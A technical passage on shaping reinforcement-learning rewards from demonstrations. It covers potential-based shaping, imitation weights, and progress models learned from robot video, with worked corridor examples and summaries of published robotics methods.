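Only the constrained agent beat the demonstration. The gap was also large on Hopper and Walker2d, but on simple tasks such as Mountain Car the constraint did about as well as the other methods. A penalty's performance depends on its weight, so a poor choice of weight could account for some of the difference. Even so, both the fixed and the fading penalty did worse here than imitation alone.

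Later work keeps the idea of a limit. *Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards* (Wang, 2024) measures the distance between whole trajectories and requires only a loose match, so the demonstrations guide the agent without dictating its behaviour. *Policy Optimization with Smooth Guidance Learned from State-Only Demonstrations* (2024) combines the agent's closeness to the demonstrations with the task reward. It was the only method in its comparison that got a simulated four-legged robot to the goal of a maze; the others also had demonstrations but never found the reward.

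### When the demonstrations carry a requirement

The demonstrated detour, which has counted as a loss so far, may be the better route if the task reward leaves something out. Suppose the short corridor crosses a space where people work, and the demonstrator took the detour to avoid them. The task reward of 1 at the goal doesn't account for the people, so the short route is best only because the reward is incomplete. A similarity bonus with β = 0.05 then corrects for the omission, and reducing β to zero would remove that correction.

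Legged robots are the usual example. A reward for moving at the right speed doesn't specify how the robot should look while moving. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes motion recordings as a substitute for complex hand-written reward terms. *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2025) gives a weight of 0.8 to a discriminator's style reward and only 0.2 to following the commanded speed. The aim is natural, stable and energy-efficient movement that carries over from simulation to a real robot.

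A task reward can interfere with imitation. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), adding a reward for forward motion and longer episodes brought simulated characters' poses closer to the recording but made their velocity and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) less like the expert's. The quality of the imitation depended on how well the task reward agreed with the imitation reward.

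When style matters but the task must still get done, the constraint can instead be placed on task performance. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) maximises similarity to the demonstrations while keeping task performance near-optimal. The weight on the task is adjusted automatically during training, so the agent copies the demonstrations only where doing so reduces task performance little. The designer has to decide how much task performance to give up for style, which is easier to judge than a value for β. In the corridor task, an agent required to keep at least 80% of the best return could always take the demonstrated route, which keeps 81%. If it had to keep 95%, it would have to take the short corridor most of the time.

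None of these methods can be used to determine why a demonstrator did something. One recording of the long corridor looks the same whether the demonstrator was avoiding people or didn't know about the shortcut, and a β of 0.05 produces the same agent in both cases.

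## Turning similarity to demonstrations into a potential

The designer can use a similarity score as the potential Φ instead of adding it directly as a bonus. If the score depends only on the state, the invariance theorem applies regardless of the demonstration's quality.

In the corridor task, let Φ be 1 in every non-terminal state on the demonstration (the start and the long corridor's five cells) and 0 everywhere else. The goal is also on the demonstration, but its potential must be 0 because it is a terminal state. Every episode begins at the start, where Φ = 1, so shaping lowers every policy's return by 1.

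| Behaviour from the start | Return on R | Return on R + F |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.729 | −0.271 |
| Long corridor | 0.590 | −0.410 |
| Never finishing | 0 | −1 |

Making the potential ten times as large would lower every return by 10 without changing their order. Adding the same score directly as a bonus made the long corridor best at a weight of only 0.034.

The shaping reward for individual steps still favours demonstrated states. Stepping from the start into the short corridor earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, while stepping into the long corridor or staying put earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Going back to the start from the first cell of the short corridor earns 0.9. An agent that hasn't yet found the goal will therefore spend most of its early steps on demonstrated states. It behaves like an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at 1 in those states and at 0 elsewhere, by the equivalence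 that Wiewiora proved.

This potential attracts the agent to the long corridor but gives it no direction inside, where going forward, going back and staying all earn −0.1 until the agent reaches the goal. It also discourages the agent from taking the short corridor, which is the better route. With a learning rate of 1, a single step into the short corridor lowers its Q-value to −1, well below the −0.410 at which the long route's Q-value eventually settles. From then on, the agent mostly depends on random actions to find out that the short corridor is better.

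### The nearest demonstration of the same action

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built a potential like this for tasks with many states. Their demonstrations record actions as well as states, and the potential depends on both:

Φ(s, a) = max exp( −½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d) )

The maximum runs over all demonstrated states s_d in which the demonstrator took the same action a. If the demonstrator never took that action, the potential is 0. The potential is 1 in a state where the demonstrator took action a, and it falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve.

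The matrix Σ sets how far each sample's influence reaches. Brys and colleagues scaled every state variable to lie between 0 and 1 and set Σ to a constant σ times the identity matrix, which simplifies the expression to exp(−distance²/2σ). With σ = 0.2, the value in their first experiment, a demonstrated state at distance 0.2 gives a potential of 0.905, one at distance 0.5 gives 0.535, and one at distance 1 gives 0.082. A single sample therefore influences a large part of the state space.

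That first experiment was Cart Pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The demonstrator was a near-optimal reinforcement learning agent that made 5% of its moves at random. Brys and colleagues compared four learners:

- reinforcement learning without demonstrations;
- reinforcement learning with the demonstration potential;
- HAT (Human-Agent Transfer), an earlier method that trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action and starts the Q-values of the predicted actions at 1 and all others at 0;
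- the classifier alone, a decision tree with no reinforcement learning.

They generated ten demonstrations of each type and ran ten trials with each, so every average covers 100 trials. With a demonstration of 128 steps, the shaped agent learned much faster than the one without demonstrations. HAT did worse than the shaped agent because 128 steps were too few to train a useful classifier.

Brys and colleagues then varied the demonstration length from 1 step to 4,096. The shaped agent reached near-optimal policies with demonstrations orders of magnitude shorter than the classifier needed. The researchers note that two samples are enough to demonstrate a good policy for Cart Pole. For example, one sample could show a push to the left when the pole leans left, and the other a push to the right when it leans right. The sample nearer to the current state then gives its action the higher potential,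 whichever way the pole leans.

With the longest demonstrations, the shaped agent performed worse than both HAT and the bare classifier. A recording of 4,096 steps contains about 200 random moves. Each mistaken move gives the wrong action a potential of 1 in that state, and because the formula takes a maximum, correct moves nearby cannot lower it. The decision tree fits one rule to the whole recording, which smooths out most of the mistakes. So the method suits short demonstrations better than long, noisy ones.

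The second experiment used a public version of Super Mario Bros, in which the agent gains points for things such as finishing the level and collecting coins, and loses points for getting hurt. The demonstrations, each a single run through a level, came from four demonstrators of different quality. The average scores were 962 points for a suboptimal learning agent, 1,250 for a hand-coded agent that always moved right, 1,924 for a human and 2,619 for a near-optimal learning agent. The classifier did best with the hand-coded agent, whose simple rule was easy to summarise, and worst with the human, who played well but inconsistently. Over 1,000 episodes of learning, Brys and colleagues' method matched or beat the alternatives with every demonstrator.

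However, the Mario agents never received a shaping reward. Brys and colleagues used the potential only to set the starting Q-values, because combining this with shaping had worked less well in Mario, although it had worked best in Cart Pole. They suspect that Mario's state description, which left out much of the screen, may have caused unusual behaviour. The results are good evidence that demonstrations can supply useful starting values, but only indirect evidence about shaping rewards. Brys and colleagues also say that the method needs tuning, since the designer has to choose σ as well as the scale of the potential and how to apply it.

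### Adding an action's potential back

A potential that depends on the action isn't covered by the state-only theorem. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan worked out this case in 2003, with the shaping reward

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The discounted sum telescopes as before, but it now leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The agent therefore learns the Q-value Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Subtracting the same number from every action in a state was harmless, but here the subtraction can change which action looks best. To recover the right choice, the agent must add the potential back and pick the action with the highest sum of learned Q-value and Φ(s, a).

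Suppose that in the corridor task Φ(s, a) is 1 for the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state and 0 for every other action. In the last cell of the long corridor, the demonstrator entered the goal:

| Action in the last cell | Q* on the task reward | Learned Q-value | Learned Q-value plus Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Go back | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

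An agent that picked the action with the highest learned Q-value would stay where it is. The shaping would have led it to avoid the demonstrated action in a state where the demonstrator was right.

Adding Φ to the learned Q-values also guides the agent early in training. The Q-values all start at 0, so the sum is just Φ, and the agent tries the demonstrated action first. Without the addition, the agent has no initial preference for the demonstrated action, and the term −Φ(s, a) penalises that action as soon as the agent takes it.

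Brys and colleagues cite the 2003 proof for their claim that poor demonstrations can't compromise optimality. For Cart Pole, where the potential entered the reward, the claim holds only if the agents added the potential back when choosing actions, but they don't mention this step when describing their method. The Mario agents didn't need it, because the potential never entered their reward.

Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, do include the step. They wanted potentials for robot arms, where both states and actions are continuous, and trained two kinds of model on the demonstrations. One, a normalizing flow, estimates the probability density p(s, a) of each state-action pair, from which they compute

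Φ(s, a) = c log( p(s, a) + ε )

The small constant ε stops the logarithm from going to minus infinity where the density is zero. It also makes the potential almost flat far from the demonstrations, so an agent there gets little guidance. The other model is the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose output is multiplied by c to give the potential. Unlike the discriminator in GAIL, this one learns to distinguish demonstrations from a generator's imitations, and it stays fixed once the agent starts training.

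Wu and colleagues use TD3, a learning algorithm with two networks that estimate Q-values and a third, the actor, that chooses actions. They train the actor to maximise the learned Q-value plus the potential Φ, which matches the theory. The guarantee then depends on how well the actor maximises this sum. They warn that a potential with sharp peaks around the demonstrations can trap the actor in a local optimum, so the designer has to tune the model's smoothness.

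They tested the method on simulated peg insertion and pick-and-place tasks, with five runs per method. Agents with either potential learned the tasks (the GAN version in four runs out of five), while TD3 alone never found the goal and behavioural cloning succeeded only from some starting positions. To test poor demonstrations, they simplified the insertion task to two dimensions and used demonstrations that lifted the peg too high. Some of the demonstrated actions also pushed the peg off the best path at points it had to pass through. Agents with either potential still learned the optimal policy. An agent trained on a weighted mix of task return and imitation also learned it with one weight on the task return, but not when that weight was a hundred times smaller.

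With a near-optimal demonstration, an agent using the GAN potential learned a good insertion policy on a real Franka arm in about 200 episodes, while TD3 alone failed. Performance then dropped because the agent straightened its path to save time and the peg began to hit the holder. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a contact penalty to the task reward. Potential-based shaping can't fix this problem because it preserves the optimal policies of the task reward, which doesn't penalize contact.

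### Advice in the form of a reward

Designers often have advice in the form of a reward, such as "earn 1 for pushing the cart the way the pole leans". A discriminator's output or a frame-by-frame score is also advice of this kind. Using the advised reward as the potential can lose information. If an expert gives the same action a potential of 1 in two successive states, then without discounting, the shaping reward for moving from one to the other is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as if the expert had given no advice.

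Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, looked for a potential whose shaping reward would equal the advised reward, R†. The requirement is

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

which rearranges to

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

This has the form of the equation for a Q-value, with −R† as the reward. The agent can therefore learn Φ by the same method as its ordinary Q-values. After every step, it makes the correction

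Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + η [ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

where η is a second learning rate. It then uses the latest estimates of Φ as a potential that changes during training.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this preserves the optimal policy. In their derivation, shaping shifts the Q-values by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of training. If Φ₀ is 0 everywhere, the shift is 0, so the agent doesn't need to add anything back to the Q-values.

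In their first experiment, an agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with advice that rewarded every move right or down. When they added the advice directly to the task reward, the agent found a loop that let it collect the extra reward repeatedly, and it got worse with training. With the learned potential, the agent learned considerably faster than one without advice. The second experiment used a version of Cart Pole with episodes of at most 10,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps in the last tenth of training, over 50 runs. The first column of numbers uses the best discount factor for each method.

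| How the agent used the advice | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Learned potential | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Directly added advice did fairly well here because looping does no harm in a task whose aim is to keep going. The learned potential worked best with γ = 0.4, far below the 0.99 that suited the other two forms of advice.

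Five years later, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the proof contains an error. The derivation adds up rewards from the first step of training, so its result is correct only for the first state and action. For a state visited at time t, the sum starts at t and leaves a shift of −Φ_t(s, a), where the potential is no longer 0.

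In the original paper, Harutyunyan and colleagues also proved that once Φ has converged, the shaping reward equals R† on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned Q-value is then in effect training on R + R†, with R† added as the direct bonus that the method was supposed to make safe.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem on a 2 × 2 grid with an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent with the learned potential never settled on the optimal policy, even with more random exploration. When they corrected the method by adding Φ_t back each time the agent chose an action, it found the optimal policy.

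However, when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ negative, and Φ keeps falling as the agent learns it. Suppose Φ for a good action was −0.5 when the agent received the shaping rewards, so the action's Q-value is 0.5 too high. If Φ has since fallen to −1, adding it back makes the Q-value 0.5 too low, and the agent avoids the action the expert recommended.

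Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and learns Φ separately, as before. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ is learned from −R†, so −Φ estimates how much advised reward will follow. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the advice no longer influences the agent's choices. PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on the 20 × 20 grid and in Cart Pole.

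PIES is close to a direct bonus that fades. For any fixed policy, the value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their values, so Q − ξΦ estimates the return on R + ξR†. While ξ is large, a PIES agent can therefore prefer the same wrong behavior as an agent with a direct bonus. If the advice in the corridor task were 0.2 for each demonstrated state, the agent would at first prefer to stay on those states forever. Without a time limit, it might take very long to finish an episode, and ξ falls only between episodes. Behboudian and colleagues' tasks all had time limits. PIES has an advantage over fading the bonus itself because it keeps Q and Φ separate, so lowering ξ changes the agent's choices at once and the agent doesn't have to unlearn the advice.

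The designer still has to choose C. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used C = 5 for the bad expert and C = 50 for the good one, which requires knowing how good the advice is. A designer who doubts the advice can choose a small C and give up some learning speed.

### Potentials that depend only on the state

If the potential ignores actions, the agent has nothing to add back and the demonstrations don't need to include actions. Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained such a potential by inferring a reward function from the demonstrations. They describe each state by features f₁, f₂, … and use an existing algorithm to find weights that make the demonstrated trajectories score well. The weighted sum w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … is the potential Φ(s). Because it summarises all the demonstrations, a few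 conflicting samples affect it less than they affect a potential based on the nearest sample.

This static version satisfies the theorem as long as the programmer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops. Suay and colleagues also tried a dynamic version, which treats the inferred reward as advice and learns a potential from it by Harutyunyan and colleagues' method. They claim invariance for both versions, but Behboudian and colleagues later found an error in that method, which also affects the dynamic version.

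They compared both with the earlier methods in a maze and in Mario. The maze gives −1 per step and larger penalties for hitting walls, and its ten demonstrations reached the goal by inefficient routes. The ten Mario demonstrations came from a person who averaged 1,224 points. The maze results are averaged over 25 trials and the Mario results over 10.

| Learner | Maze: total reward over 150 episodes | Mario: total points over 20,000 episodes | Mario: episodes needed to pass the demonstrator |
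|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −152,000 | 20.1 million | 11,000 |
| Inferred reward, static potential | −94,000 | 22.3 million | 10,000 |
| Inferred reward, dynamic potential | −114,000 | 25.7 million | 4,000 |
| Nearest demonstrated action | −160,000 | 22.3 million | 12,000 |
| HAT | −150,000 | 13.3 million | never |

The static version was clearly best in the maze, although its first episode was the worst of any method. In Mario, its total was indistinguishable from that of Brys and colleagues' method (p = 0.98). The dynamic version learned Mario fastest by a wide margin, but that doesn't make its claim to invariance valid, because a method that adds the demonstrator's inferred reward to the task's reward can do very well when the demonstrator was after the same points.

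By the end of training, Brys and colleagues' method was scoring 1,268 points per episode in Mario, close to the demonstrator's level, while plain Q-learning reached 1,410. The difference from Q-learning was of borderline significance (p = 0.059). Suay and colleagues point out that the shaped agent would eventually catch up, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how soon, and 20,000 episodes weren't enough. From the score alone, it would be hard to tell whether the agent was learning slowly or the demonstration had changed the task.

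Video can supply a state potential too. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, marked the positions of the knees and feet by hand in YouTube videos of running, at four moments per half step. They used them to train a simulated two-legged body from a 2017 running competition. The best of three formulas they tried gives each body part a potential of

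1 / √(dx² + dy²)

where dx and dy are its horizontal and vertical distances from the position in the video. The total potential is the sum over the body parts.

This formula has no upper limit. At a distance of 0.1 the potential is 10, at 0.01 it is 100, and for a perfect match the program would divide by zero. The telescoping argument for endless episodes requires bounded potentials, so strictly the guarantee needs a cap, which could be set by adding a small constant to the distance. Even with a cap, a foot passing very close to its recorded position would bring a large reward followed by an equally large penalty, which could make the Q-values harder to learn.

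The method worked well anyway. Malysheva and colleagues built a strong baseline from techniques used by the competition's top ten entries and ran each experiment five times. After 12 hours of training, the shaped agent ran twice as fast as the baseline, and it was still much faster after 24. A video of a real person gave better results than one of a cartoon or computer game character, even though the person used their arms and the simulated body had none.

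They then replaced the video with a poor runner, the baseline agent after 12 hours of training. An agent shaped towards this runner was about as good as the baseline after 12 hours, and more than twice as good as the runner after 20 hours. The bad demonstration didn't speed up learning, but it didn't limit the agent to the runner's performance either, which is what one would hope for from a potential.

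Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, use a single recording of states and compare the agent with it by time step, as DeepMimic's clock does. At each step, the program gives the agent the next demonstrated state as a goal g, and the potential is minus the agent's distance from it:

Φ([s, g]) = −d(s, g)

The goal changes from step to step, so the potential would normally depend on something outside the state. Wang and colleagues avoid this by making the goal part of the state. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, an agent that falls behind the recording loses some reward at that moment but recovers it, after discounting, by the end. With a direct bonus, it would keep losing reward for being late.

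Wang and colleagues prove that the best actions don't depend on the goal, even when the goal is part of the state, because it affects neither the task reward nor the environment's transitions.

Wang and colleagues also reuse experience by relabelling it. After an episode, the program stores extra copies of the transitions, replaces their goals with states the agent reached, and recomputes the shaping reward for each copy, leaving the task reward unchanged. The proof assumes that each new goal depends only on the previous state, goal and action. Wang and colleagues say that their implementation satisfies this approximately, so the guarantee for the full method is also approximate.

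The tests of D-Shape used open grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells, with 30 runs per method. With an optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than ordinary Q-learning, an adapted version of Brys and colleagues' method, and Q-learning with the same distance used as a direct penalty. The poor demonstrations stopped between 2 and 12 steps from the real goal, and D-Shape still learned the optimal policy with all of them. Q-learning with the direct penalty also learned the optimal policy when the penalty's weight was well chosen, but more slowly. With a larger weight, its agents moved away from the optimal policy.

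When Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that most of the gain came from the potential and the rest from relabelling. Adding goals to the state without either made no difference. The grids were a favourable test because they had no obstacles. A demonstrated state was nearly always in the direction of the goal, so distance to the recording was close to the ideal potential V*. A demonstration that took a real detour would have been a harder test.

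### Demonstrations of a different task

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, consider demonstrations of a task that is similar but not identical to the new one. A robot arm is given recordings of a peg being inserted into one hole and must learn to insert pegs into holes of other shapes or in slightly different places. Copying the recordings would fail every time, but it would still bring the peg to roughly the right place.

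The potential estimates a state's value in the original task. Success in that task gave a reward of 1, so a demonstrated state's value is that reward discounted by the number of steps remaining. Guo and colleagues train a network to output this value for demonstrated states and 0 for states picked at random from the whole state space. Without training on the random states, the network could output anything in unfamiliar states and send the agent in arbitrary directions.

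They also train the agent on the new task with a higher discount factor than the one they used to compute the values. Suppose the values use 0.9 and the new task uses 0.95. Along a demonstration each state is worth 0.9 times the next one, so following the recording earns

0.95Φ(s′) − 0.9Φ(s′) = 0.05Φ(s′)

at each step before success. With equal discount factors this would be exactly 0. In the corridor task, the first cell of the long corridor would have a potential of 0.656 and the start 0.590. Stepping into the long corridor would then earn about 0.03, and stepping into the short one, where the potential is 0, would earn −0.59. This potential also gives a direction, because it rises with every step towards the goal. Guo and colleagues prove that following the demonstrator still earns a positive shaping reward on average if the new task's transitions differ little enough from the old one's.

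Changing the discount factor doesn't break the invariance guarantee, because the shaping term and the agent both use the new value. The potential was computed with the old value, but the theorem allows any function of the state as a potential. The guarantee applies to the new task with its new discount factor, so a designer who cares about speed should check that the same policy is still optimal with the higher discount factor.

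In simulation, Guo and colleagues gave the arm 40 recordings of 50 steps each from a single hole and ran each method five times. They report that their method learned faster and reached higher success rates than the alternatives, including GAIL and an agent that replayed the recordings alongside its own experience. They also used the trained policies to insert pegs on a real Franka arm. The zeros in unfamiliar states are a sensible precaution when the new hole is near the old one. If the new hole were on the other side of the table, the potential would keep drawing the agent back to the old hole's position, and the agent would have to find the new one largely by chance.

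## Progress models learned from demonstrations

Similarity to a demonstration can show that a robot is on a good route without showing which way it should go. Robotics researchers therefore often train a progress model, which estimates from camera images how far the task has advanced, usually on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. A designer can use this estimate as the potential in potential-based shaping.

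In the corridor task, number the demonstrated states from k = 0 at the start to k = 5 in the last cell of the long corridor, and let Φ = k/6. The goal keeps a potential of 0 because it is terminal. The short corridor isn't in the demonstration, so suppose the model gives its cells 0 as well. With γ = 0.9, moving along the long corridor from state k brings

forward: (0.9 − 0.1k)/6

back: −(0.9 + 0.1k)/6

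In the middle cell (k = 3), a step forward earns 0.1, staying earns −0.05 and a step back earns −0.2. With the flat similarity potential, all three earned −0.1. The start has a potential of 0, so shaping leaves every return from there unchanged and the short corridor remains best. But on the first move, the agent earns 0.15 for entering the long corridor and nothing for entering the short one, so it will probably try the long one first.

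In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding progress with rewarding similarity. They cut one successful recording into overlapping five-frame clips and gave each clip a progress value based on its position. During training, a network finds the clip most similar to the robot's last five frames, anywhere in the recording, so the robot can pause or move at its own speed. The agent receives a reward of 1 only when a confident match is further along the recording than all previous ones. Agents rewarded with the similarity score itself, using the same network and recording, did worse across nine simulated tasks.

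The confidence check mattered too. In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt collected half as much reward as the successful one with the check, and 1.89 times as much without it. This reward is not potential-based, because the agent loses no reward when it loses progress. The agent can't collect reward for the same progress twice, but it can still learn to prefer a demonstrated detour.

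### Labelling the frames

Labeling a demonstration by time takes the least effort. Frame t of a video with T frames gets a progress label of t/T, without anyone having to watch the video. This works for short tasks that always take about the same time, such as picking up a cup.

Labelling each frame by the fraction of the video that has elapsed works badly for folding a T-shirt. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a fully flattened shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the person had taken to flatten it. Suppose one person flattens the shirt in 10 seconds, another takes 90, and both then fold it in 30. The flat shirt gets 10/40 = 0.25 in the first video and 90/120 = 0.75 in the second, so a network trained on both has two different targets for the same picture.

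Chen and colleagues have people mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. They compute the average share of the time that each stage takes, and use these shares to set the progress value at each stage boundary. Within a stage, progress rises evenly with time. In the example, flattening takes 25% of one video and 75% of the other, or 50% on average, so the flat shirt gets 0.5 in both. Halfway through folding, the shirt gets 0.75 in both.

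Their model first estimates the stage and then the progress within it. Some training videos have a section played backwards, so that the model also learns from examples of falling progress. On 36 attempts by a real robot, it correctly classified all 12 successes, 11 of 12 partial successes and all 12 failures. ReWiND, an earlier model trained on time labels, got 12, 8 and 7 right.

Chen and colleagues used the model to choose which parts of recordings a policy should imitate. During training, the policy learned at full weight from stretches where progress clearly rose and ignored stretches where it fell. The policy then folded flattened shirts 83% of the time and crumpled ones 67% of the time, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary imitation of the same data. This is strong evidence that the model can distinguish good work from bad, but it doesn't test the model as a reward, because the recordings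 were fixed and no agent could learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Learning from comparisons

Time labels also make sense only for successful recordings. If a robot drops its object halfway through a video, it has not made steady progress, and it is hard to decide what number to give each frame. It is much easier to judge that the attempt went worse than a successful one.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to learn time-based progress from successful recordings and to pick the better of two videos. The pairs compare a success with a failure at the same task, a video that matches the instruction with one of a different task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. Every video is cut down to eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The training set has more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as videos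 of people.

Adding comparisons helped the model rank attempts by quality, which time labels do not capture. Liang and colleagues measured how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is none. Training on progress labels alone gave a score of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed recordings as well raised it to 0.64. The correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95. A model can therefore score highly on successful recordings and still rank failed attempts poorly, even though these make up much of an agent's early training.

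### The missing discount

Given a progress model, the obvious reward for a step is the progress it makes, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This looks like potential-based shaping but leaves out the discount factor. It can be split into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is the correct shaping reward, and its discounted sum over an endless episode is −Φ(s₀). The remainder is a direct bonus for arriving in a state with high progress. Over the whole episode, the agent earns

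−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), so it maximises the discounted sum of the progress values of the states it visits. This favours reaching a state that looks advanced and staying there. A γ close to 1 makes the bonus on each step small, but later bonuses are discounted less, so staying forever at progress p is worth (1 − γ)p/(1 − γ) = p, whatever γ is.

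The table shows the effect in the corridor task, with Φ = k/6 multiplied by a weight and added to the task reward.

| Behaviour from the start | Discount included, any weight | Discount missing, weight 1 | Discount missing, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | **0.729** | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Long corridor | 0.590 | **0.781** | 0.971 |
| Wait in the last cell of the long corridor | 0 | 0.683 | **1.365** |

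At weight 1 the agent takes the detour, and above a weight of 1.2 it stops one move short of the goal.

The incentive to stop is stronger when finishing is risky. Suppose a robot holds a peg above its hole at a progress of 0.8. An attempt to insert the peg succeeds with probability q, which raises progress to 1. Otherwise the robot drops the peg, progress falls to 0 and the episode ends. If the agent earns only its change in progress, the attempt is worth 0.2q − 0.8(1 − q) = q − 0.8 on average, while holding still is worth 0. The agent therefore does better to hold still whenever q is below 0.8. Now suppose the shaping term includes the discount, success earns a reward of 1 and terminal states have a potential of 0. Holding still forever is then worth −0.8 and the attempt is still worth q − 0.8, so the attempt is better if it has any chance of success.

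Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, derive the same sum and call the result a "semantic trap". Their correction is to restore the discount and add a reward for completing the task:

r = r_gold + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r_gold is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise.

Tan and colleagues' progress model compares two moments of a task, using several cameras so that the robot's hand can't hide the object from all of them. It expresses a gain as a share of the progress still to be made, and a loss as a share of the progress already made. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as +0.5, and falling from 0.6 to 0.3 as −0.5. The running total always stays between 0 and 1, though small errors still accumulate. To limit this, they average three estimates: one built up step by step, one that compares the current images with the start, and one that compares them with a picture of the finished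 task. They trained the model on about 3,400 hours of video and adapt it to each new task with one human demonstration.

On eight real tasks, including insertion, folding and assembly, policies trained with the shaped reward succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. The sparse-reward agents used a different learning algorithm, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal (81.0% and 79.9%), but the shaped agents needed fewer attempts to reach most of their final success rate (395 compared with 560).

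The correction itself was tested on three of the real tasks. Removing the policy-invariant reward lowered the average success rate from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robots settled in states that were nearly good enough, as the derivation predicts. However, the uncorrected reward in that derivation also lacks the term that rewards finishing, so the missing discount may not account for the whole drop.

### States that look advanced after a wrong move

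The progress estimate can be wrong even when the formula is correct. For example, a robot that pushes a plate towards a rack and then past it may produce an image that closely resembles one from late in a successful recording. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that no score based only on progress can distinguish this push from a good move if both end at the same estimated progress.

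Their alternative scores each move using a network trained only on successful recordings. The network takes the instruction and the four frames before the move, and predicts how the image's embedding should change over the next half second. The reward compares the direction and size of the predicted and actual changes. A perfect match scores 1. A change in the right direction but half the predicted size scores 0.35, no change scores about −0.3, and a change of the predicted size in the opposite direction scores −1.

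Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on 400 attempts at four real tasks. Their score ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine, which is worse than guessing. On the real robot, policies guided by the new score succeeded in 69 of 200 trials, compared with 56 for Robometer, 45 for Robo-Dopamine and 34 for plain imitation. The lead over Robometer in these trials is small enough to be due to chance.

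In simulation, agents trained on the new score learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost every time, while agents trained on Robo-Dopamine's progress estimate learned neither task. On the microwave task, Zhang and colleagues found a true success rate of only 0.5% among the 20% of training checkpoints with the highest Robo-Dopamine reward. But they had given the agents the progress estimate itself as a reward at every step, with no reward for success, which naturally encourages agents to hover in states that look close to completion. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the same model used as a potential, which is how Tan and colleagues use it.

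If the progress estimate were used as a potential, the same mistake would slow learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that moves from a state with an estimate of 0.5 to a useless state with an estimate of 0.8 immediately gains 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and loses the 0.8 later. It may return to that state many times before its Q-values reflect the loss. Zhang and colleagues' score doesn't include this later subtraction, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply to it either.

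### Progress that is lost and regained

Time labels only increase during a demonstration, so a model trained on them may keep predicting increasing progress even as a cup slips out of the gripper. The agent then earns a positive shaping reward for the action that dropped the cup. Adding reversed recordings to the training data helps only a little, because a cup floating back down to the table in a reversed video looks nothing like a falling cup.

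Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, train on real mistakes without giving them exact numbers. For a cup that falls and is picked up again, the labels record only that progress after the fall is lower than before it and lower than after the recovery. If p is the estimate for a frame after the fall, and p_before and p_after are the estimates at those two reference moments, the training penalty is

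max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

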